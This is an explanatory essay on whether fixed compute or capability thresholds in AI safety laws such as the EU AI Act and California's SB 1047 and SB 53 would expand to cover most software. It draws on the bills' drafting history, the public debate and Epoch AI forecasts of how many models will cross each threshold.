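# Would AI Safety Thresholds in Law Come to Cover Most Software?

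## What is the claim that AI thresholds will cover most software?

An AI safety threshold determines which artificial intelligence models are subject to safety duties under the law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 both set one, as did US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked on entering office. All three base it chiefly on the amount of computation used to train a model. Legislators wanted to cover a handful of very advanced systems and leave smaller companies alone. Critics say that as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, a fixed threshold will come to cover ordinary models, then the programs that use them, and finally most software. Defenders answer that lawmakers can change the threshold, and that a model maker's duties do not apply to everyone who uses the model.

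A small company that trains a model in 2030 as able as the best models of 2024 will probably not need a fortune to do so. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, states, "Capability at a fixed level becomes cheap quickly." Whether the company is legally a "frontier" developer depends on how the law defines its threshold. An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the company, or very nearly, because it judged models against the performance of a large 2024 training run. SB 53 would not cover it if the training used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If chips became cheap enough for the company to use more than that, SB 53 would make it a frontier developer, but with light duties, because the heavy ones fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. A rule that covered only models close to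 the best of 2030 would not apply to the company.

### Models, compute and products

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a set arrangement. To train it, a developer feeds it data and adjusts the numbers until its outputs improve. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations needed to do this. Most of these operations today are floating-point operations (FLOP), which add or multiply numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure the amount of work done, not its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to how fast it goes. In Heim and Koessler's example, a single Nvidia A100 chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second completes 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would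 take about ten thousand such chips a year. In practice it would take more chips, because they rarely sustain their rated speed for that long.

A legal threshold uses such a quantity to trigger duties. Above it, the developer must, for example, test the model, report serious incidents or publish a safety plan. Compute is a practical choice because more of it generally gives a more capable model, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and its cost keeps small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler defend it on these grounds, but only as a first filter to help regulators decide where to look harder. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Definitions that nest proxies like this can easily stop serving their purpose, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

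Drafters also have to choose which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on broad data, because the fine-tuning that follows usually adds only about 1% more compute, and because other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. California's law also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. This choice matters more than it used to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering have both become more important relative to pre-training. Neither approach counts the compute used for answering, so a model can become more capable without getting any closer to the threshold.

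Heim and Koessler use "model" for the trained numbers and the source code, and "system" for everything beyond them, though they admit that nobody has settled the boundary. An accounting program, for example, might have a button that drafts reminder letters. The firm that sells it has trained no model. Its program sends the customer's details to a model on another company's computers and prints what comes back, which makes the firm a downstream developer. The 10^25 FLOP line in the EU's Act applies to general-purpose models, while the European Commission's *Article 3* defines an "AI system", broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or recommendations. The accounting program may well be an AI system, but that does not make its seller the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP.

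### Four kinds of threshold

A *fixed compute threshold* is a set amount of training compute. For example, SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A *fixed capability threshold* is a set level of performance that stays the same even if models later reach it with less compute. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 included one. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". According to the LawAI paper, the most capable models at the time used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. The threshold was therefore somewhat above any model then on the market, and a company in 2030 would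 need a model slightly better than the best of 2024 to reach it.

Better algorithms could let a model meet a capability threshold with very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, there would be eight doublings between 2024 and 2030, and performance that once took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^23. Such a model would fall far below a fixed compute threshold but still meet a fixed capability threshold. People often confuse the two when they argue about coverage. Algorithmic progress alone can bring ever smaller developers over a capability threshold, whereas a compute threshold covers more of them mainly as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow.

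A threshold based on capability covers a wide range of software, but it is vague. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* objected that SB 1047 left regulators to decide what "similar" performance meant, which made the bill's numerical threshold unclear. A developer also cannot measure what a model can do until after training it.

A *frontier-relative threshold* is set relative to the most advanced model of the day. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, study one version, which covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Other versions use capability. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, concern models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) contrasts this definition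 with any fixed threshold for model size or compute.

A *developer-size test* measures the company rather than the model. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must provide a high-level transparency report, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis, and the statute also requires them to report critical safety incidents.

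Real laws combine these tests, and whether they join them with "or" or "and" greatly affects what they cover. The May 2024 text of SB 1047 attached its capability test with an "or", so that test could only add models. For its heavier duties, SB 53 joins its compute and revenue tests with an "and", so the revenue test can only exempt developers from those duties.

The EU's AI Act is the hardest to classify. It counts a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. Heim and Koessler argue that the definition moves with the frontier, because legal certainty would have required legislators to name a date if they had meant the frontier at a particular time. If they are right, the compute threshold should change too.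 Until the European Commission changes it, the Act combines a definition that moves with the frontier and a fixed compute threshold, and the threshold is the part developers can check in advance.

### What it means for a threshold to rise

The phrase "a threshold that rises with progress" can describe two opposite situations. In one, the threshold rises as the best models improve, so the law still covers few models. In the other, the threshold stays fixed and models pass it, the most advanced first and the rest later. Only in this case does coverage expand towards most software.

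The difference is clear if one threshold is fixed at 10^26 operations and another is set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. In 2024, the largest run used roughly 5 × 10^25 operations, which would put the relative threshold at 5 × 10^24. The relative threshold would be stricter, because the leading models would exceed it and no model would exceed the fixed one. If the largest run grew a hundredfold, to 5 × 10^27, the relative threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, four times the 2024 record, would then exceed the fixed threshold but not the relative one. Similarly, Kumar and Manning forecast that through 2028, more new models will exceed the fixed thresholds each year, while the number near the frontier will stay roughly steady.

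Some thresholds move for reasons that have little to do with the frontier. The final text of SB 1047 required that a training run also cost more than $100 million at market prices. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a run must be larger to meet the test. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this matters for safety, because the models outside the bill would grow stronger as prices fell and algorithms improved.

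A threshold set in effective compute would instead take fewer actual operations to reach as algorithms improve. Its proponents would index it to a year, much as economists correct for inflation, so that "10^25 FLOP of 2023" means however many operations later algorithms need to match what 10^25 FLOP achieved in 2023. This is close to a fixed capability threshold, and it would cover the company of 2030.

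Keeping the threshold "up to date" could mean lowering it or raising it, and Heim and Koessler give the case for each. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold if the aim is to keep covering the same level of capability. They are also a reason to raise it, because start-ups and academics will by then be able to reach that level too, and they would have to do the paperwork and the regulator would have to check it.

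### The claim in five premises

Laid out in full, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. The line stays fixed.
2. More models cross it.
3. Duties pass from models to the products that use them.
4. Most software comes to use such models.
5. Nobody updates the law in time.

The premise about a fixed line concerns the law as enacted, while the premise about updating concerns what legislators and regulators do afterwards. A fixed number that is diligently updated can work much like a line defined relative to the frontier. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold and Bernardo therefore call regular updating by a capable body a critical design consideration. SB 53 has a state department recommend new definitions every year but leaves any change to the legislature.

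The kind of threshold settles some of these premises before anyone looks at evidence.

| Kind of threshold | The line stays fixed | More models cross it | Duties pass to products | Nobody updates the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed compute | True by definition | Open; depends on cheaper hardware and larger budgets | Open | Open, and decisive |
| Fixed capability | True by definition | Open in principle; almost any progress makes it true | Open | Open, and decisive |
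| Frontier-relative | False by definition | Open; depends on how many developers keep up | Open | Matters much less, since the line moves by itself |
| Developer-size | True of the dollar figure | Open; the test ignores models | False for small firms, where the duty depends on size | Open |

The type of threshold does not by itself determine how many models it will cover. A fixed compute line would keep covering few new models if training runs stopped getting bigger and cheaper. They have not stopped, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for frontier training compute. A frontier-relative line could also cover more than a few models, because twenty companies could in principle train models of nearly the same size.

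A size test alone would be a poor way to identify AI developers. A bank with $2 billion in revenue easily meets the size test in SB 53, but it has no duties as a frontier developer unless it has also trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. When a law requires a developer to meet both a size test and another test, small software firms avoid the heavier duties however the other test's threshold changes.

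Whether most software comes to use such models depends on what software companies find worth buying, not on any kind of threshold.

### Three readings of "most software"

Like the premises, the conclusion that "most software will come under regulation" is ambiguous. It can mean at least three things, which later sections test one by one.

The claim can mean that most developers would owe duties. The maker of the accounting program would have to file reports, keep a safety plan or answer to a regulator because of the model its button calls. This is the alarming reading, and it requires all five premises. It depends most on the premise that duties pass from models to products, since a firm that only sends text to someone else's model hasn't trained a model that could cross a threshold.

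It can also mean that most products contain a regulated model, which could become true even if the threshold never expanded to cover more models. If a frontier-relative rule covered just ten models, and nine in ten programs sent their requests to one of them, most software would contain a regulated model, but the firms that sell it might have no obligations under the rule. The prevalence of regulated models therefore doesn't show that most software companies are regulated, though a law that covers only ten models may still affect most software.

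The claim can also mean that the law indirectly burdens most products. The company that trains the model spends money on tests and reports, and may raise its prices, release a model later, or add conditions to its contracts with downstream developers. These changes can affect the accounting firm even if the law requires nothing of it directly. Some burden of this sort is likely wherever a covered model is widely used, so on this reading the dispute is about its size. An added cost of a fraction of a cent per letter would make the claim true, but it would give nobody much reason to oppose a law.

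## Where did the claim arise, and how was it answered?

The argument began over draft laws with low thresholds. In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a federal licensing scheme for advanced AI. Critics objected that its thresholds were low enough to cover ordinary developers as well as the leading laboratories. The group responded by moving to tiers, so that a developer's duties would depend on its model's tier. Tiers reduce the burden on developers just above a low threshold, but if each tier starts at a fixed number, cheaper computing will move ordinary models into the middle tiers and eventually into the top one.

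The dispute became much more intense once a legislature considered its own threshold. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for dangerous abilities. A developer could have avoided most of these requirements by first showing that the model would be safe. The public argument was largely about who would count as the developer of a covered model, both at the time and in the future.

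### The first definition of a covered model

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered a model that met either of two main tests. The first was training compute "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in 2024". The second was whether the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance", judged by "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the performance of state-of-the-art foundation models". A further clause covered a model that fell short on one particular benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

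Zvi Mowshowitz, who became the bill's most thorough defender, said the performance test served the same purpose as the compute test. He considered 10^26 operations the best available guess at where advanced capabilities begin, so he thought the law should cover any model with those capabilities, even if better algorithms had let its developer build it with less compute.

In the February text, the compute test contained the words "in 2024." Read literally, the test applied only to training done in 2024, and later models could qualify only through performance. In its analysis for an April 2 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted that the drafters had meant to delete the words in an earlier round of amendments, and that Wiener had agreed to remove them.

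Without a stated year, it would have been unclear which models a new one had to resemble. Developers in 2030 will get more out of 10^26 operations than developers did in 2024. If the comparison was with models trained on 10^26 operations at the same time as the new one, the required performance would have risen as algorithms improved, and a small developer would have found it about as hard to reach as before. If it was with any model ever trained on that scale, the required performance would have stayed near that of the oldest and weakest ones.

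The April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) included the year again, but in a different place. Its compute test had no date, but a separate performance test covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The date made this a fixed capability threshold, because what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024 does not change.

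The April wording depended on what a developer could expect from a given amount of compute, so the developer could apply it before training began. Mowshowitz read it as describing a competent, state-of-the-art training run of that size, whether or not anyone carried one out in 2024. On his reading, a company that used 10^26 operations to train a poor model would not have lowered the standard for everyone else. He thought the wording could be clearer on this point.

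### What the critics objected to

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI companies Fast.ai and Answer.ai, thought the definition too broad. General-purpose models have many uses, most of them harmless, and he warned that the bill could "inadvertently criminalize the activities of well-intentioned developers". He also expected it to make AI less safe. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, which collects statements against the bill, quotes him saying it could reduce transparency and collaboration.

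The word "criminalize" overstates the risk. Under the April text, the criminal risk came from perjury, meaning a false certification to the state. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the full duties. Howard's complaint about breadth is more serious, and it doesn't depend on the criminal penalties.

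Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, objected to the performance test on competition grounds. If a start-up learned to match the leading models with a tenth of their compute, a compute threshold alone might not cover it, and its lower compliance costs would help it undercut larger rivals. The performance test would remove that advantage, which Chilson believed was its purpose. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made a similar complaint about the whole bill, which he said "effectively cements the biggest tech players" as winners.

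Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future, called the bill "the most brazen attempt to hurt startups and open source yet". He claimed that its drafters openly aimed to regulate any model that could compete with OpenAI's. He was right that the performance test covered models as good as the leading companies'. But OpenAI's next models would have been among the first covered, and nothing in the definition shows that the drafters wanted to protect the company.

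The Context Fund's own objections were different. It found key terms uncertain and thought this invited abuse by regulators. It also considered the bill slow to change compared with scientific processes such as peer review. It thought the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would oversee developers, would be an attractive target for industry capture. Finally, it complained that the bill did not address threats from less advanced models. This last objection is hard to reconcile with Howard's, since a bill that addressed those threats would have had to cover more developers.

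These objections concern how the bill would have worked from the start, or the vagueness of its terms, so none is quite the claim that coverage would grow to include most software. The argument that coverage would grow came up in a forum discussion of the bill. Mowshowitz had set out the bill's duties in a flow chart. The first step exempted any developer whose model would use fewer than 10^26 operations and perform worse than the best models of 2024. A commenter replied that matching those models would become easier over time.

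The reply is correct because it follows directly from the definition. But it doesn't settle how many companies would train such models or how much the law would require of those that did. Mowshowitz answered both questions.

### Few developers train from scratch

Mowshowitz argued that most companies would never have a covered model of their own because they would build on somebody else's. The bill's definition of a developer excluded "an application developer using sourced models", so the seller of the accounting program would have had no obligations under it. Modified models had different rules, which drew separate criticism. Mowshowitz expected it to be years before a small developer trained a covered model from scratch, and he thought it would be reasonable to ask that developer for some reports.

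A forum participant made a rough guess that fewer than twenty American companies would be training models with 10^26 operations in 2030. Training on that scale is an industrial process with economies of scale, so most firms would rather license a model or pay to use one. This argument is sensible for the compute test but weaker for the performance test, because the compute needed to meet that test falls every year. If it falls to about 4 × 10^23 operations by 2030, as the nine-month doubling implies, a run that cost $100 million in 2024 will cost around $400,000, even if the price of computing doesn't fall. Many universities and mid-sized companies could afford that.

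It is less clear whether they would want to. A company that can rent a much better model has little reason to train a 2024-level one, unless it needs to keep its data private or wants full control of the model. So Mowshowitz was probably right that most software companies would stay out of scope, but his argument does not show that the number of covered developers would stay small.

The same arithmetic affects his answer to Chilson. He expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what developers spent on compute. That is plausible for a $100 million run, where an illustrative $1 million spent on tests and paperwork would add 1% to the developer's costs. For the $400,000 run, the same $1 million would be two and a half times the cost of training. Small developers could save money by copying the safety protocols of larger ones, as Mowshowitz suggested, but the bill did not reduce the duties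 for cheaper models. It reduced only the fines, which it capped at a share of the model's development cost (10% for a first violation).

### A cheaper model is no less dangerous

Mowshowitz himself described the future that the critics predicted. By 2027, he thought, much smaller models might perform at the level people then expected of GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model. The bill would then apply to many more companies, and perhaps none of them could honestly claim an exemption. He didn't think this would make the law too broad, because a low training cost doesn't change what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do or make it any safer.

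If the law is about what a model lets people do, this is hard to fault. It would be strange to require safety tests for one model but not for an equally capable rival because the rival cost less to make. This also partly answers Chilson, because a start-up would lose an advantage it had only because the law was based on the wrong measure.

However, the danger that a new model adds also depends on what people can already get elsewhere. The thousandth model with some ability gives a criminal very little that the first 999 did not. The bill's definition of a hazardous capability didn't account for this. It covered any capability that enabled a catastrophe that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The comparison was with having no covered model at all, so a capability counted even if dozens of other covered models already offered the same help.

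This wording was meant to stop two companies that release equally dangerous models from each escaping responsibility by pointing to the other's. Mowshowitz wanted to keep that protection but narrow the comparison, so that a developer could count safe covered models among the alternatives. One forum participant preferred to require developers to ensure that releasing a model did not make hazardous capabilities significantly easier to acquire. As models at the level of 2024 became common, developers training them would have had to do less and less to comply with that rule.

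### The limited duty exemption

Mowshowitz's remaining answer was about what a covered developer would have to do. Under the April text, a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption" if its developer could reasonably rule out that it had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The hazards were extreme, such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage.

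The developer could claim the exemption before training by comparing the planned model with an existing one. The planned model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability. The existing model had to either have an exemption already or fall outside the law and manifestly lack hazardous capabilities. The developer then certified its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury. A developer without a suitable comparison had to meet the law's full duties during training, and could claim the exemption afterwards if its tests supported it.

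From this Mowshowitz concluded that a future developer whose model matched the best of 2024 would have very few obligations, so long as the model stayed behind the state of the art of its own day. The text doesn't fully support that conclusion, because being weaker than the leading model isn't enough. A stronger model must itself have an exemption. The alternative comparison, with a model outside the law, would rarely help a small developer, because a model that is covered because it should perform as well as a frontier model of 2024 can hardly also score below one that is not covered.

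How well the exemption works therefore depends on whether a developer can show that a more capable model is safe. If one can, developers of weaker models can rely on that result, and each time a stronger model qualifies, more of them can drop the full duties. In practice, the full duties would then apply to increasingly capable models, even though the definition of a covered model stayed the same. But if no developer can show that a strong enough model is safe, small developers behind the frontier would have nothing to compare their models with. They would have to take on the full duties during training and do the testing themselves.

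Mowshowitz believed he could give reasonable assurance about the models on the market in spring 2024, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3. But those models were below the threshold, and he expected such assurance to become harder to give. He advised developers to judge a model's dangers on the assumption that users would get around its safeguards. Jessica Taylor, another participant in the debate, thought no developer could give such assurance in good faith. If she was right, the exemption would have been least useful in the future that worried the critics.

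Mowshowitz answered that the definition was clearly not overly broad and would not be for the next few years. He doubted that it ever would be, but conceded that breadth would eventually become "a reasonable concern". He and the forum critic therefore agreed that a performance test tied to 2024 would cover more models over time, but disagreed about whether those models should be covered.

### How the definition changed

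The legislature's June 5 text dropped the performance test they were arguing about and added a condition on cost. The bill now covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Zvi Mowshowitz called this "the Big Flip" and thought it severely weakened the bill. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, Wiener defended the narrower focus on what he called "well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models".

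The change fully answered the objection about 2024, because a small company that matched that year's best models for $400,000 would have had no duties. The change also abandoned the principle that equally capable models should be subject to equal duties, which had been the best argument for the original definition.

The bill went through twelve versions in 2024, whose dates appear in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

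| Version | Models covered |
| --- | --- |
| February 7 (introduced) | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance |
| March 20 | The same two tests, with "in 2024" still there by mistake |
| April 8, April 16, April 30 and May 16 | More than 10^26 operations, or the performance expected of a 2024 model trained with that much |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute |
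| June 20 and July 3 | As on June 5, plus covered models that someone fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10^25 operations; a state body resets both compute figures from 2027 |
| August 19 and August 22 | As in July, but the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million |
| September 3 (enrolled) | As on August 22 |

The June 20 version resulted from a hearing on June 18. In its analysis for that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed abolishing the limited duty exemption and letting the Frontier Model Division update the definition from 2027. Losing the exemption mattered less than it would have in April, because the small developers who might have needed it were already out of scope. The committee also stressed that the $100 million figure was part of the definition and that only the legislature could change it.

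The final text, which the California Legislature enrolled on September 3, transferred the power to update the thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the agency was to issue regulations setting the compute thresholds for training a new model and for fine-tuning a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve them. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds of 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 would stay in force until it acted.

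The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise with consumer prices from 2026. Any other change required a new law. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented this as a permanent guarantee that no agency could impose duties on people who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model.

This arrangement limited the agency in one direction only. A model had to pass both the compute test and the cost test, so the agency could have narrowed the law as far as it liked by raising the compute threshold. If it had lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations, the law would still not have covered a new model that cost less than $100 million to train. One forum participant had answered the worry about 2024 by pointing out that the standards for a covered model would change after 2027. That was true of the compute figures. But an agency that wanted to cover cheap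 models with dangerous abilities would have needed the legislature's help, and one that did nothing would have left the law with a fixed compute threshold and a cost floor. (How such a floor behaves as computing gets cheaper is a separate matter.)

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate agreed to the amended text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that he was concerned about which models the bill covered. In his veto message, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

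The governor's objection was close to the opposite of Howard and Chilson's earlier one. They feared that the bill would cover too many developers, while he complained that it judged models by their size and cost. The performance test in the spring versions would have partly met his objection, since it applied to small models that could be expected to perform like a frontier model of 2024. It would not have covered a small model that was dangerous in one narrow field, such as biology, because the benchmarks in the definition measured general performance.

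## How fast would a fixed threshold cover more models?

How fast a fixed threshold covers more models depends on whether the law sets it as an amount of compute or a level of ability. A compute threshold covers more models as training runs get larger, though better algorithms may keep some models below it by reducing the compute needed for the same result. A capability threshold covers more models as it becomes cheaper to develop models with that level of ability.

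### Forecasts for a compute threshold

Kumar and Manning based their April 2025 forecast on the Notable Models dataset from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that compiles much of the public data on training compute. They modelled how each year's releases would be spread across different sizes of training run, then counted the models above each threshold. They used data from 2017 to 2023 to make predictions for 2024 to 2028.

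The median forecast is that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations (90% interval: 103 to 306), and 81 with more than 10^26 (45 to 148). These are running totals, and each year is expected to add more models than the year before. The number of new models near the frontier is forecast to stay roughly steady, at 14 to 16 a year.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar results with a more detailed model. It first projects the size of each year's largest training run from developers' hardware spending, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the length of a run. It then assumes that other models will trail the largest one roughly as they have since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below. Finally, it projects how many notable models will appear in a year, draws that many from this distribution,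 and counts those above the threshold. When Epoch AI tested the approach on past data, the projections were fairly accurate even five years ahead.

The median projection has about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. It reaches 80 about a year before Kumar and Manning's median. The total roughly triples in the first year, but grows by only about 70% a year after 2028.

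Two other scenarios give an idea of how much the answer depends on money.

| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

The conservative scenario assumes a serious disappointment for the industry, in which developers finish the clusters they are already building and then stop making them bigger. Even so, the number of models above 10^26 reaches 61, because developers who were behind catch up to the fixed threshold. Raising the threshold would only briefly delay this growth. In the median scenario, models pass 10^27 about a year after they pass 10^26, and more than a hundred have done so by 2030.

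The finding that most helps the critics comes from Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, in which 10^26 operations goes from being the frontier in 2025 to being average in 2030. That average is among notable models, a group that leaves out most small ones. Still, if this projection holds, a threshold of 10^26 chosen to single out a handful of extraordinary systems would cover a fairly typical notable model by 2030. The critics are right that a fixed threshold covers more models over time, and probably right that this takes years rather than decades.

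Neither forecast accounts for how developers will respond to the law itself, which could matter. A company that finds the duties expensive might stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations and use the remaining compute for longer reasoning when the model answers, which no compute threshold counts.

### Bigger budgets matter more than cheaper chips

In Epoch AI's median scenario, more models cross a fixed threshold mainly because developers spend more, rather than because computing gets cheap enough for ordinary companies to reach it. Spending on the largest training run triples every year. Hardware gives only 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, because chips get about 1.4 times faster but also somewhat more expensive. Runs also get about 13% longer. Together, these increase the computing used in the largest run by four to five times a year.

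A developer whose largest training run uses C operations, and whose runs grow by a factor of g each year, reaches a threshold T after log(T/C) / log(g) years. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and a company's largest run today uses 10^24, fivefold annual growth, which frontier runs have had, would bring it to the threshold in just under three years. If the company's budget stays flat and its runs grow only because hardware improves, g is 1.3 and reaching the threshold takes more than seventeen years.

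The same point holds in dollars. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at the start, they cost about $46 million after three years and $21 million after six. That is a large discount, but a firm that sells accounting software still won't spend $21 million on a training run. The companies that a fixed compute threshold will add in the next few years are mostly the ones that are raising enormous sums to train models. (Over twenty or thirty years the discount would become large enough to change this.)

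The computation used to train the largest models could also grow more slowly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a training run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 specialised chips (GPUs), and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time and needed many of them to serve its users and run experiments. Josh You thought that tying up around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

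That constraint has since eased. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia's standard chip of the period. The minimum of 200,000 would now be about an eighth of that capacity. With a million H100s, a laboratory could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so one company could put dozens of new models above the EU's threshold if it had a reason to make them.

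### What the actual counts show

The counts are less informative than the forecasts. In a list that ends in mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It put two of them above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. It could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded 10^25. So even if all 33 belonged on the list, the number of models above the EU's threshold could have been anywhere from 33 to 55.

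They may not all belong. The institute rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of them. It gives no number for eight, and instead reasons from the developer's resources and the quality of the model. It estimates others from the compute used by models with similar benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model over the EU's threshold.

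Counting models takes considerable judgement, as Inflection-2.5 also shows. Inflection AI said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The list still includes it because it outperforms Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10^25 FLOP.

The problem is much worse for 2026, because nobody outside the companies knows the compute of the models most likely to be above the thresholds. Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models gives no compute figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new models that do have figures come largely from companies that publish their weights, the trained numbers that anyone can then download and run. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold.

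Among models with known compute, the expansion seems to have stopped. The largest known run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary is still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. If the trend of fivefold growth a year had continued, the largest run in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27. The leading companies may have made such runs without disclosing them, or they may have put their new chips to other uses. *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* says that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperforms it on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, made at different times, are nearly equal, at 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. The estimates are too uncertain for us to tell from the public record whether the forecasts of 2025 are on track.

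Inferring compute from performance won't fill the gap, because the method compares newer models with older ones and overestimates the newer models' compute as algorithms improve. The institute also declined to use it for models such as OpenAI's o1 that use extra compute to reason before answering.

Published counts also disagree for duller reasons. Most depend on what the counter treats as a model:

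- Companies release many versions of one trained model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one, because R1 is V3 with further training. A law that counted every version separately would reach a much higher number.
- The "notable" models in its projections are those that set a record, attract many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or have some historical importance. It knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations, of which 156 were notable and only 84 were both notable and had a compute estimate. Models near the frontier are nearly always notable, so this matters little for 10^26 today. It will matter more by 2030, when 10^26 is some way behind the frontier and the projection of 235 could be well short of the full number.
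- "Frontier" has no fixed meaning either. Epoch AI uses it for a model that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. California's statute uses it for anything above 10^26.

### When the law fixes an ability instead

Suppose a law covers any model at least as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in the year the law takes effect, and training that model costs $100 million that year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of a each year, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, then training an equally capable model after t years costs $100 million divided by (1.3a)^t.

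| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after 3 years | Cost after 3 years | Compute after 6 years | Cost after 6 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | $5.7 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | $320,000 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.7 million | 1.4 × 10^23 | $28,000 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | $210,000 | 2.1 × 10^21 | $440 |

In the sixth year, the $28,000 training run uses about 1/700 of the compute needed to reach a fixed compute threshold, but a fixed capability threshold still covers the model it produces.

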